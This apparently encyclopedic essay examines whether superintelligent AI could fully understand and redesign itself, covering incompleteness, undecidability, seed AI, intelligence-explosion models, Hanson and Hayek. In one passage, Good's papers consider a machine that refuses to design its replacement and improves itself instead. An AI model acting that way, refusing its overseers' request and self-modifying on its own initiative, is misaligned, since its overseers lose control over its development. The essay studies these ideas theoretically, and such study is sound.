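# Whether Superintelligent Agents Could Fully Understand and Redesign Themselves

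## What self-understanding means, and why its limits matter

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether such an agent could fully understand itself, and use that understanding to rebuild itself, is a question for logic and computer science as much as for the study of AI risk. The question matters most to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. Many versions of that idea assume that a capable enough agent will understand its own workings and will therefore be good at self-redesign, which means deliberately changing its own design or building a successor.

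Some people expect a superintelligence to understand itself roughly as an engineer understands a machine. Because it is software, it could study the files that define it for as long as it likes and test changes on a copy. Humans can't do this with their neurons, but on this view that limit is an accident of biology and is weak evidence about minds in general.

The other camp expects every mind to stay partly opaque to itself, however intelligent it becomes. One reason is size. A mind's picture of the world has to include the mind, and a complete picture of the mind would seem to leave no room for the rest of the world. Another reason is self-reference, since an agent that forecasts the future must also forecast its own reaction to the forecast. Finally, some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome in essentially fewer steps than by running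 them. If thinking is such a process, an agent has no quick way to predict what it will conclude.

The two camps often talk past each other, because "understand" covers several abilities and an agent can have some of them without the others.

### Four abilities under one name

Take a modern chess program, in which a neural network scores positions and a search procedure looks ahead through possible moves.

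Self-description means having a complete and correct record of one's own design or code. Someone can give a chess program such a record simply by copying its source code and all the numbers in its network into a folder it can read.

Self-prediction is working out what one will do before doing it. Suppose someone sets up a position and asks a game-playing program which move it will play. The program can run its whole search and report the result, but by then it has already chosen the move. To predict its choice, it would need a way to reach the same answer with less computation.

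In self-verification, an agent proves that it, or a changed version of itself, has some property. Suppose the program is about to swap its search routine for a faster one, and wants a proof that the new version will never play an illegal move. This may be quite easy. If the program only ever picks from a list supplied by a short move generator, the proof need only cover the generator, whatever the network computes. Proving that the new version will never lose to the old one would be much harder.

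Self-explanation means having an account of one's own workings that is shorter than the full record and shows why they produce their outputs and what a change to them would do. Suppose a chess program prefers a knight move to a pawn push. The full record of its computation contains many millions of multiplications that end in a slightly higher score for the knight move. The record is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the preference depends on the opponent's weak king, or how deleting a tenth of the network would affect the program's endgames.

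A system can easily have one of these abilities without the others. An exact copy of the program, running a few minutes ahead on a second computer with the same inputs, predicts every move the program will make but doesn't explain any of them. A human grandmaster can explain a good deal about a move without any record of the neurons involved. Optimists point out that an AI can read its own code, but this establishes only self-description, and the engineer's kind of knowledge is mostly self-explanation. The pessimists' arguments from self-reference apply to self-prediction and self-verification, and an agent might fail at both in general and still explain itself well enough to find plenty of improvements.

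Improvement does not require understanding. Evolution, which the forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* calls "dumb", produced humans from apes. The post offers this as a weak proof that intelligence can increase without an intelligent designer. A machine's continued improvement therefore doesn't show that it knows why it is improving.

### What "permanent" could mean

Even people who agree that self-understanding has limits can mean very different things when they call the limits permanent.

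A universal limit applies to every agent and every subject. For example, no agent can get news from a distant star faster than light can carry it, however intelligent the agent is and whether or not the news is about the agent.

A reflexive limit prevents an agent from fully understanding itself, but it does not prevent a larger agent from understanding it. A computer with one gigabyte of memory cannot hold a full, uncompressed snapshot of that memory and still have space to work on it. A computer with two gigabytes can do this for the smaller machine, but not for itself. An agent under a reflexive limit can grow until it understands everything it used to be, but the limit then applies to the larger agent it has become, so its self-understanding stays one version behind. This may be tolerable for self-redesign, since an agent could build a larger one to inspect it, provided it has some reason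 to trust the inspector.

An economic limit lasts only while understanding takes more effort than it is worth. Perhaps a team could work out what every part of the chess network does, but if training a better network from scratch takes a week and the analysis takes ten years, nobody will finish the analysis. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* predicts that a self-improving AI will make the same choice, since it can turn to some other approach if it cannot deduce what it needs about a program in reasonable time. Greater intelligence would not necessarily remove this limit. It makes analysis easier, but it may also come with a larger and more tangled design to analyse, so the effort required could keep pace with the ability for a long time.

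### Three theorems

Arguments that self-understanding has permanent limits rely heavily on three results from mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and popular accounts overstate all three.

The oldest is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, which concerns whether formal systems can verify themselves. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a machine can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, holds that no consistent formal system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

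The proof relies on encoding formulas and proofs as numbers, which lets the system, F, use arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could check that proof and so also prove that F proves G. This contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument can be carried out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

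The limit applies to a system's proof of its own consistency. A stronger system can prove that F is consistent, and the simplest way to get one is to add "F is consistent" to F as a new axiom. The new system then cannot prove its own consistency, and the same is true of each further system built this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theories have consistency proofs that mathematicians would generally accept, though not within the theories themselves. The theorem does not apply to theories too weak to express the needed arithmetic, such as the standard first-order theory of Euclidean geometry. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

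The theorem applies to an artificial agent that accepts a conclusion only if one fixed formal system proves it. It does not obviously apply to an agent that relies on tests and probabilities, as engineers mostly do. The encyclopedia entry describes attempts to apply Gödel's theorems to the philosophy of mind as controversial, and caution also seems right when applying them to machines.

The halting problem, which grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 work, is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No single procedure gives the right answer for every program and input. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The procedure's answer about this program would be wrong either way. Problems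 like this, which no single procedure answers correctly in every case, are called undecidable.

This limit is universal, but it applies only to all-purpose procedures. Many particular programs are easy to settle. An instruction to repeat something forever plainly never halts, and software tools have proved that certain device-driver routines in Windows always finish. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with fixed memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a large enough observer could determine whether it halts by watching for a repeat. But for a machine with a million two-state parts, the number of possible states has about three hundred thousand digits. For physical machines, then, deciding whether any given program halts is possible in principle but can require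 an impractical amount of computation, and no plausible increase in intelligence would make brute force practical.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends the undecidability of halting to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do. If a property concerns a program's behaviour rather than the wording of its code, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) use the example of computing n + 1 from n. Even for this simple task, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it does the task correctly.

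No program can always tell whether another program computes n + 1, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. For any program x and input w, we can write a new program that takes n, runs x on w, and returns n + 1 if that run ends. This program computes n + 1 if x halts on w, and otherwise never returns anything. A checker that always recognised programs for n + 1 could therefore tell whether x halts on w. The same argument works with "plays legal chess" or "never harms its owner" in place of "computes n + 1".

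*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single machine that decides whether any given function has a property, but not deciding whether one particular function has it. People who cite the theorem against self-knowledge often miss this distinction, even though an agent trying to understand itself has only one program to study. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* builds on the distinction, arguing that a self-improving AI needs answers only about the specific programs it is working on, and that it may answer "don't know". Once that answer is allowed, one can write a series of ever better halting detectors, each of which gives up on infinitely many programs and is right about the rest.

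The point is correct, but it doesn't show that an agent can answer the questions it most needs to settle about itself. Gödel's theorem gives an example of a program that a reasoner that relies on F gets stuck on. The program lists the proofs of F one after another and stops if it finds a contradiction. If F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving F consistent. Someone with other grounds for trusting F can still correctly conclude that the program never stops.

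A self-redesigning agent could also avoid hard cases by moving towards designs that it can check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to the question whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard of alignment, and conclude that this is undecidable. They recommend that designers choose architectures that guarantee the property, and guarantee that the model always halts, instead of trying to certify arbitrary models after the fact. An agent that followed this approach would have to give up every design it could not check, and some of those may be the most capable.

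### Selection slack

Selection slack is the room a competitor has to keep traits that don't help it survive or grow, without being displaced. The term "slack" comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who uses it more broadly for any absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *Another look at slack* adds that an agent can have slack under a constraint if it has a buffer against it. For example, a law against sleeping under bridges applies to the rich but changes nothing for them. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) describes an imaginary animal that must evolve three parts of an eye in order. Each part raises its food needs by 1 per cent and is useless until all three are present. An animal with one part dies under perfect competition, but in a less competitive world it can survive, and its descendants may eventually see.

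The dispute about self-understanding matters here because much of what people value may be a competitive disadvantage. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, Joe Carlsmith lists consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, and describes the fear that extreme competition would eliminate them as inefficient. (Beren Millidge is less inclined to see competition as a threat to them. In the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, he traces human values themselves to harsh selection.) Natural selection works slowly and without a list of each trait's disadvantages, but an agent with full self-explanation would have one. If the agent could find every trait that slows it down, see what removing each would break and prove the trimmed version safe, then competition among equally skilled rivals might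 eliminate anything that is valued but doesn't help them compete. If self-understanding has to stay partial, some of those traits might survive because nobody can locate them or is willing to risk removing them. But they would be protected only while the ignorance lasted and only if it happened to cover the right traits, and none of the three theorems guarantees either condition.

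## The proposal of an AI that reads and rewrites its own design

Since the 1960s, writers on AI have described machines that redesign themselves, but they differ on how much such a machine must understand about itself. In the earliest argument for an intelligence explosion, the machine needs almost no self-understanding.

### Good's argument from design

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

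Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is better than they are at designing machines. Since people could design M1, M1 should be able to design a better machine, M2, given similar time and money. This inference is fairly safe, although thousands of people will probably have worked on M1, and Good's definition only requires it to outperform each of them individually. The inference from M2 to M3 is weaker because the next improvement may be harder to find, and the definition doesn't guarantee that M2 is better than M1 by enough to find it.

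M1 doesn't have to understand itself to do any of this. It could build M2 on different principles, much as an engineer who knows nothing about neurons can build a calculator that beats him at arithmetic. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, as a child does. He thought his theory of how groups of neurons cooperate would make its behaviour only "partly explicable". He believed people would have to understand more about brains or thought to build it, but he declined to guess what principles later machines would use.

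Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had suggested educating a machine like a child, teaching it "its own construction", and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. These lessons would give the machine a description of itself, plus whatever its builders could explain. Both papers also consider a machine that refuses to design its own replacement. Good replies that it could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment, which may take even less self-understanding than designing a successor. In a note, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as some firms and countries do, but he thought there were better explanations of why people aren't cleverer.

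Good does rely on self-understanding for safety. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. To tell them that, the machine would have to know a good deal about what it would do and why. A machine without this knowledge could therefore start an intelligence explosion without being able to meet Good's condition for safety. Good returned to part of this problem of self-knowledge in 1971, when he considered a machine that tries to predict its own decision.

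### The seed AI

In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) proposes a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also increases the AI's ability to make further improvements.

His argument for the value of understanding starts with the weaknesses of evolution, which changes a design in small steps and can't plan several changes together. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many words are redundant. Giving a spare word to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But in any complex organism, the change would wreck almost everything built on the old code unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes because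 they know what the parts are for.

A mind that knew its own design in this way could find improvements that blind trial would almost never reach, and it would need less slack to do so. In Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack*, an animal has to evolve the three parts of an eye one by one. A designer who understood eyes could install all three at once.

Yudkowsky divides the growth of a seed AI's understanding into four stages. In the first, the AI rewrites code without changing the underlying method, as an optimising compiler does when it makes a program run faster. He doesn't count this as real understanding. In the second, the AI grasps what pieces of code are for, so it can see what two different implementations of the same list have in common. In the third, it can connect simple measures of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, with particular algorithms, and so could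 in principle invent new algorithms. In the fourth, it can trace a continuous line from what intelligence is, through how its own thinking works, down to its source code and stored data.

Yudkowsky expects that a young AI would understand only small parts of itself and that its programmers would do most of the work. Human culture has grown faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed roughly the same. He contrasts this with a seed AI, which would also improve the mind doing the work.

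One of the two claims behind most of his optimism is that a weak AI would find itself no harder to understand than any other complex system. This amounts to denying that self-understanding has a limit of its own, and he gives little argument for it. If the argument from size is right, understanding oneself is harder than understanding another system of equal complexity.

The other claim is better supported. If humans can build an AI with roughly human intelligence, Yudkowsky argues, it would be biological chauvinism to insist that the AI could never learn to do the programming humans had already done. That seems right, but what the AI learns depends on what the humans knew. The builders of a hand-designed seed AI could tell it what each part is for, whereas the builders of a trained neural network can teach it how to train a capable system without being able to explain what the training produced.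 Today's leading AI systems are trained networks, so they are closer to what Good expected than to a seed AI. For them, Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that they could keep improving much better than it supports the claim that they could explain themselves.

Yudkowsky wrote the seed AI paper in 2002 and said in a mailing-list reply (Yudkowsky, 2006) that many of his opinions had changed since then. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process good at improving other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research and neither outcome has occurred, but people still do part of that work, so this is not yet a clean test of his argument.

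His technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which closes *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), is about how much an AI gains by using its thinking to make better or faster minds. This includes improving algorithms and adding more or faster computers. Self-understanding was part of the definition of a seed AI, but in this report it is one of several possible sources of gains.

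### What software makes easier

*Levels of organization in general intelligence* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) both list advantages that a mind in software would have over a brain. Four of them matter most for self-understanding, and they support different abilities.

| Advantage | What an agent can do with it | Ability it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Look up its exact design and keep a record of each step it takes | Self-description; also self-verification, since a proof about a program needs the exact program |
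| Exact copies | Run a copy ahead of itself, or try out a change on a copy | Self-prediction, at the full cost of running the copy |
| Editing | Alter or remove one part and watch what happens | Self-redesign directly; evidence for self-explanation |
| Added hardware | Think for longer, or store an older version of itself and study it | None directly; analysis gets cheaper, but there may be more to analyse |

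Exact copies and editing are most useful together. An AI could remove one part from a copy of itself, observe the result, and restart the copy from the same moment with a different part missing. A neuroscientist can't do this with a patient's neurons. By repeating the experiment millions of times, the AI would collect a huge number of facts such as "without this part, chess play gets slightly worse".

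How well such facts explain a system depends on its design. If the parts work fairly independently, testing each separately may be enough. If they interact, the effect of removing two together can't be worked out from the effects of removing each alone. A system with a thousand parts has about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three, and a large neural network has far more than a thousand parts.

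Yudkowsky hopes that perception could help an AI understand its own design. He compares human programmers to a blind painter, because people have no sense for code. An AI with something like a sense organ for programs might notice their structure as easily as people notice faces. This would be an advantage for software that has a structure to notice, but it is harder to say what the AI would perceive in billions of numbers adjusted by training.

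Some kinds of self-improvement do seem to require a much more modest kind of self-knowledge. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) points out that an agent built only to maximise its expected reward may have no model of itself, and so may be unable to protect or improve its own hardware. But the self-model it needs for this can be very simple. The agent only has to know that a certain computer runs it and that a faster one would run it better.

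### Why an agent might want to understand itself

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would seek to understand themselves. He reasoned that changes to an agent's own software or hardware are especially valuable to it because the benefits last for the rest of its existence, so an agent without a good model of itself would have a strong reason to develop one. This prediction seems plausible for an agent with long-term goals, but it doesn't show that such agents will succeed. Humans have long wanted to understand their own minds and still don't fully understand them.

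David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), addressed the gap in Good's argument between M2 and M3. He assumed that people will create human-level AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily push further to get more intelligent systems. Improving a learning algorithm and running it for longer would qualify, but having children would not. He also assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which M2 needs to keep the process going.

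Neither assumption mentions self-understanding, and neither does the definition of an intelligence explosion in Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012). The first assumption can hold even if nobody understands the systems that the method produces. But if self-understanding turned out to be essential for design, and harder for more intelligent minds, each gain in intelligence would bring a smaller gain in design ability than the one before, which would cast doubt on Chalmers's second assumption.

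Bostrom comes closest to making self-understanding a requirement. He writes that a seed AI might at first improve through trial and error, by acquiring information, or with help from its programmers, but that at later stages it should understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms and structures for itself. He does not specify how much understanding that takes, and it could be far less than full understanding.

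### Where difficulty enters the rate of improvement

Bostrom also gives a formula that makes the disagreement easier to state. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality, whether from the AI, its makers or anyone else. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

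If an agent has to understand itself before it can improve, the difficulty of doing so is part of recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the design work and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because a mind twice as clever is twice as hard to analyse, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even as the agent gets cleverer. An explosion that depends on self-understanding therefore requires the agent's skill at analysing itself to grow faster than the difficulty of the task.

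An agent can also improve without understanding itself, for example by buying more chips or training a successor on better data. Its rate of progress depends on how hard the easiest available improvement is. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes around 30 sublevels on which an AI might improve, from its hardware to its master algorithm. Returns on each level diminish quickly, but gains on different levels may multiply one another. An agent stuck on one level could therefore progress on others for some time, though it isn't clear that this would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

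Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the most extreme possibility, in which capability grows without limit in a finite time. Economists often model the growth rate of capability, A, as kA^r, where k and r are constants. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. (In Bostrom's terms, and with effort proportional to capability, r is greater than 1 only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises.)

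These models treat improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI has to design a change, make it and then use the improved system for the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as an hour, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

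Capability can grow without limit in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total. In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, digital researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough, because rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to more than any finite number of years. The gains in capability must also add up without limit, though each gain may be small, or even smaller than the last.

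Opacity can also slow an explosion by lengthening the generation time. Any time an agent spends studying itself before a redesign is part of that generation time, as is any time spent finding a proof first, which the Gödel machine requires. An agent that skipped these checks would still have to wait for new chips or training runs. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and he mentions that strain from a system's growing size or complexity could stop the process early.

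Ord's result rules out much less than it may seem to. As far as he knows, nobody in the field expects capability to become infinite, and growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote. He considers even a steady tenfold speed-up dangerous enough, because it would fit a decade of human-paced AI progress into each year.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson doubts that insight into a design matters as much as the seed AI story suggests. In the 2008 debate that makes up most of the collection, Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.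 The team had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. If he is right, self-explanation gives an agent only part of what it needs. An agent may know exactly how a change would alter its reasoning and still not know whether the changed version would be better at designing bridges, because that depends on bridges and the people who use them.

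Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. The two cases do differ, since better software didn't improve the team's brains. But a fast loop still needs a source of small insights. An AI could perhaps create its own community by running many copies of itself, although copies that think alike may be a poor substitute for thousands of different users.

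Hanson also objects that a mind can be extremely useful before anyone understands it. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", emulations of particular human brains. He explained to Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that there are two ways to move an old program to a new computer. One is to watch it, guess how it works and write a replacement. The other, which Hanson proposes for brains, is to make the new computer behave like the old one and run the program unchanged. This works even if nobody understands the program.

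Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, replies that emulating computers is easy only because people designed them. In a follow-up post, he compares the brain to proteins, which computers simulate badly despite what biologists know about them. In a mailing-list exchange about fast AI, a correspondent asked Hanson for one case in which someone first reproduced a useful biological effect by copying its low-level parts without understanding the principles. Hanson said he knew of no important cases, though he didn't think this settled the matter.

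These are good reasons to doubt that brain emulation will be easy, but they don't apply to AI. An AI is already software, so anyone with its files and a suitable computer can run another copy. Hanson's point about unexplained minds is therefore more secure for AI than for the brains he was writing about.

Self-redesign also changes what competition could do to selection slack. Most ems in Hanson's economy are copies of a small number of very productive people, and competition pushes their wages down to roughly the cost of running them. This competition is severe, but it mostly selects among whole minds. If an excellent engineer loves gossip, an employer who can't find that trait in her mind, or can't tell what else depends on it, has to copy it along with her engineering skill. An equally good engineer who didn't gossip would still displace her.

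## Hayek's argument that no mind can explain itself

Yudkowsky assumed that a young AI would find itself no harder to understand than any other complex system. But the economist Friedrich Hayek had argued in *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on psychology, that no agent could fully explain its own operations, because explaining a thing takes a mind more complex than the thing. Some limits on explanation are practical. Nobody can forecast the shape of a particular ocean wave, for instance, because it depends on too many variables. Hayek hoped that people would keep pushing back limits of this kind, but he considered the limit on explaining oneself absolute.

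### Explanation as a kind of sorting

Hayek began with a theory of perception, in which the brain creates qualities such as red or bitter by responding alike to some signals and differently to others. The connections that do this sorting come from the past experience of the person and the species. He treated explanation as a larger version of the same activity. To explain an event, the brain builds a model of it from elements whose behaviour it already knows, and works out what they do in combination. Someone with such a model can say which elements the result depended on and how it would have differed if one of them had changed. An agent with this kind of model of itself could explain itself.

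Hayek's argument then runs as follows.

1. To explain something is to classify it, by building a model of it from elements one can already tell apart.
2. Anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies.
3. So an agent can explain only things less complex than itself.
4. No agent is less complex than itself, so no agent can fully explain itself.

The word "fully" matters because Hayek distinguished explaining the principle of a thing from explaining its detail. Most people know roughly how a clock works, but they couldn't say how fast a particular clock will run before someone builds it. Hayek believed his own book explained the principle on which minds work, but he ruled out a detailed explanation, which would identify the physical events that make up a particular thought and predict where the thought will lead.

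*Beyond Complexity* (Cheung, 2011) notes that scholars commonly connect the argument with Hayek's politics. A mind that can't explain itself seems poorly placed to design a whole society by reason. But the argument depends on the claim that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies. Hayek found that claim plausible, and thought it important enough to need a stricter proof.

### What Hayek counted

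Hayek measured the complexity of an object by the number of headings under which a classifier sorts it, and the complexity of the classifier by the number of different responses it can give. If an object may or may not fall under each of n headings, the classifier needs a response for each of the 2^n combinations. With ten headings it needs 1,024 responses, so by this measure it is far more complex than the object. Hayek's simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one.

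Hayek's argument is flawed because it measures the complexity of an object and of its classifier differently. Take an object with 300 yes-or-no features. The possible combinations outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, so a classifier with a separate part for each combination could not exist. Yet a row of 300 switches can register any of them. If we count possibilities on both sides, the object and the switches are equally complex, but Hayek needs the classifier to be strictly more complex.

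Hayek's count also covers every object the classifier might ever encounter, whereas an agent trying to explain itself has only one mind to model. Rice's theorem has the same limitation, since it concerns all programs and an agent may only need answers about one.

Hayek's better reason for requiring the extra complexity was that a model has to show how each element would behave in other situations, so it must hold more than a record of what happened. Any good explanation has to do this, but a short rule can cover an enormous number of situations. For example, the small chip in a pocket calculator can work out every answer in a table of sums that would fill libraries.

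Hayek gave the example of a calculator with a nine-digit display, which can't show the number of different calculations it can perform. There are 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different whole numbers whose total fits on the display, and that count alone has 18 digits. But it is exactly 500,000,000 times 500,000,000, and both factors fit on the display, so the machine can hold a short recipe that determines the number even though it can't show it in full.

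### Rules that a mind follows without stating them

Hayek made another argument in his essay "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility" (1962), later published in Spanish as *Reglas, percepción e inteligibilidad* (2018). It starts from the fact that people follow many rules they can't state, as fluent speakers do with grammar. Other people understand what we say only because their minds follow similar rules. Hayek argued that even if we state some of these rules, we must follow further unstated rules to do so.

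In *Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, a sympathetic study, Feser calls the meaning of the 1952 passage "not entirely clear" and uses these unstated rules to explain it. He compares Hayek with the philosopher John Searle, who argued that beliefs and desires have their meaning only against a background of practical know-how. Any written rule can be interpreted in several ways, and so can any further rule about how to interpret it. Eventually a person has to act without relying on another rule.

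I think this establishes that some rules must operate without anyone looking them up, but not that nobody can state those rules. An English grammar written in English is useless to someone who knows no English, but it can still describe the rules that its own sentences follow. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, often translate their own source code. An agent that explains itself to itself already has the rules it needs to understand the explanation.

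Hayek also allowed that a mind might come to state any particular rule that guides it now, but only by acquiring more complex rules, which it couldn't yet state.

In a footnote, *Reglas, percepción e inteligibilidad* connects the 1952 argument to Georg Cantor's set theory. Cantor proved that any collection has more possible groups than members. Three objects, for example, can form eight groups, counting the empty one. The proof for infinite collections starts by matching every member with a group. The members that do not belong to the group matched with them form a group themselves. If some member d were matched with this group, d would belong to it exactly when it did not, which is impossible. So the matching has left a group out.

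Hayek thought Cantor's theorem presumably implied that no system of classes can contain itself, but he said he couldn't prove it. The theorem supports this only weakly. It implies that most ways of sorting all possible texts into two piles have no program that carries them out, because there are more ways of sorting than programs. But the way a particular software agent sorts things always has a program, the agent's own.

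Hayek also suggested that Gödel's theorem might be a special case of his principle that a thinking system always follows some rules it can't state. Gödel's proof counts against this because it depends on the system being able to describe its own proofs. It establishes a limit on the system's ability to verify itself.

It may be unfair to judge the 1962 essay as mathematics. O'Shea (2020), in *Hayek's Spiritual Science*, reads it as openly metaphysical, with a "supernatural" part of nature that is more complex than our minds and almost entirely closed to them. He counts Cantor among the thinkers whose approach Hayek found most convincing. But scholars disagree about whether Hayek's ideas on the mind are science, and it is fair to check the demonstration in the 1952 book.

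### A machine that carries its own plans

Hayek also objects that a complete explanation of the world would have to include the mind's picture of the world. That would require a picture of the picture, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann met a puzzle of the same shape in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine works from a plan, the plan must apparently describe the whole machine, including the plan. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe his solution. Imagine a large container of loose parts, in which a machine floats about and assembles things. The machine has three components and a tape:

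- A constructor, A, reads instructions on a tape and builds whatever machine they describe.
- A copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, tells A and B when to work.
- The tape carries a description of A, B and C together.

The controller first has the copier make two duplicates of the tape. The constructor follows one to build a new A, B and C. The controller then attaches the other duplicate to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent had, including a tape, so it can reproduce too.

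The tape contains no description of itself, so the endless series of plans never starts. The machine follows the tape as instructions to build a new body and copies it as a mere string of marks to make a new tape, and no part of the machine needs to understand the whole.

Von Neumann thought that this kind of machine resolved a larger puzzle, which is that factories make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants as complex as they are, and sometimes more so. He proposed that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make simpler machines, while those with more can make equally complex or more complex ones. He admitted that he had no exact definition of complexity, or "complication", and described it loosely as the potential to do things. Zhang and colleagues call this minimum number of parts his complexity threshold.

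If a designer adds another device, D, and describes it on the tape, all the offspring will inherit it. Random damage to the description of A, B or C can leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a random change to the description of D may produce something useful that later generations keep. So a machine can have descendants more complex than itself without any mind having explained the machine or its descendants.

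### A program that prints its own text

Software can use the same trick. The following two lines of Python, a programming language, print exactly those two lines. Programmers call such a program a quine.

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. The second line tells Python to treat that text as a template, fill it in with the text itself, and print the result. Python goes through the stored text from left to right:

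| Symbols in the stored text | What Python prints |
|---|---|
| `s = ` | The same symbols, unchanged |
| `%r` | The entire stored text, in quotation marks: `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` |
| `\n` | A line break |
| `print(s ` | The same symbols, unchanged |
| `%%` | A single `%` |
| ` s)` | The same symbols, unchanged |

The first two rows produce the program's first line, and the last three produce its second line. The stored text corresponds to von Neumann's tape. Python uses it once as a template and once as a string to copy into the place marked `%r`. The quotation marks and `\n` print correctly because `%r` inserts the text as a programmer would type it.

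No finite text can contain an exact copy of itself as a smaller part, since the part would have to be as long as the whole. The intuition behind the argument from size is correct to this extent. The quine avoids the problem by storing a text shorter than the program, with a marker where the copy should go.

A program can also do something with its text other than print it. Changing the end of both lines from `print(s % s)` to `print(len(s % s))`, while keeping the doubled `%%` in the first line, makes the program print 50, its own length in characters.

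The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now known as his second recursion theorem, in 1938. For any procedure f that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program f makes from e.

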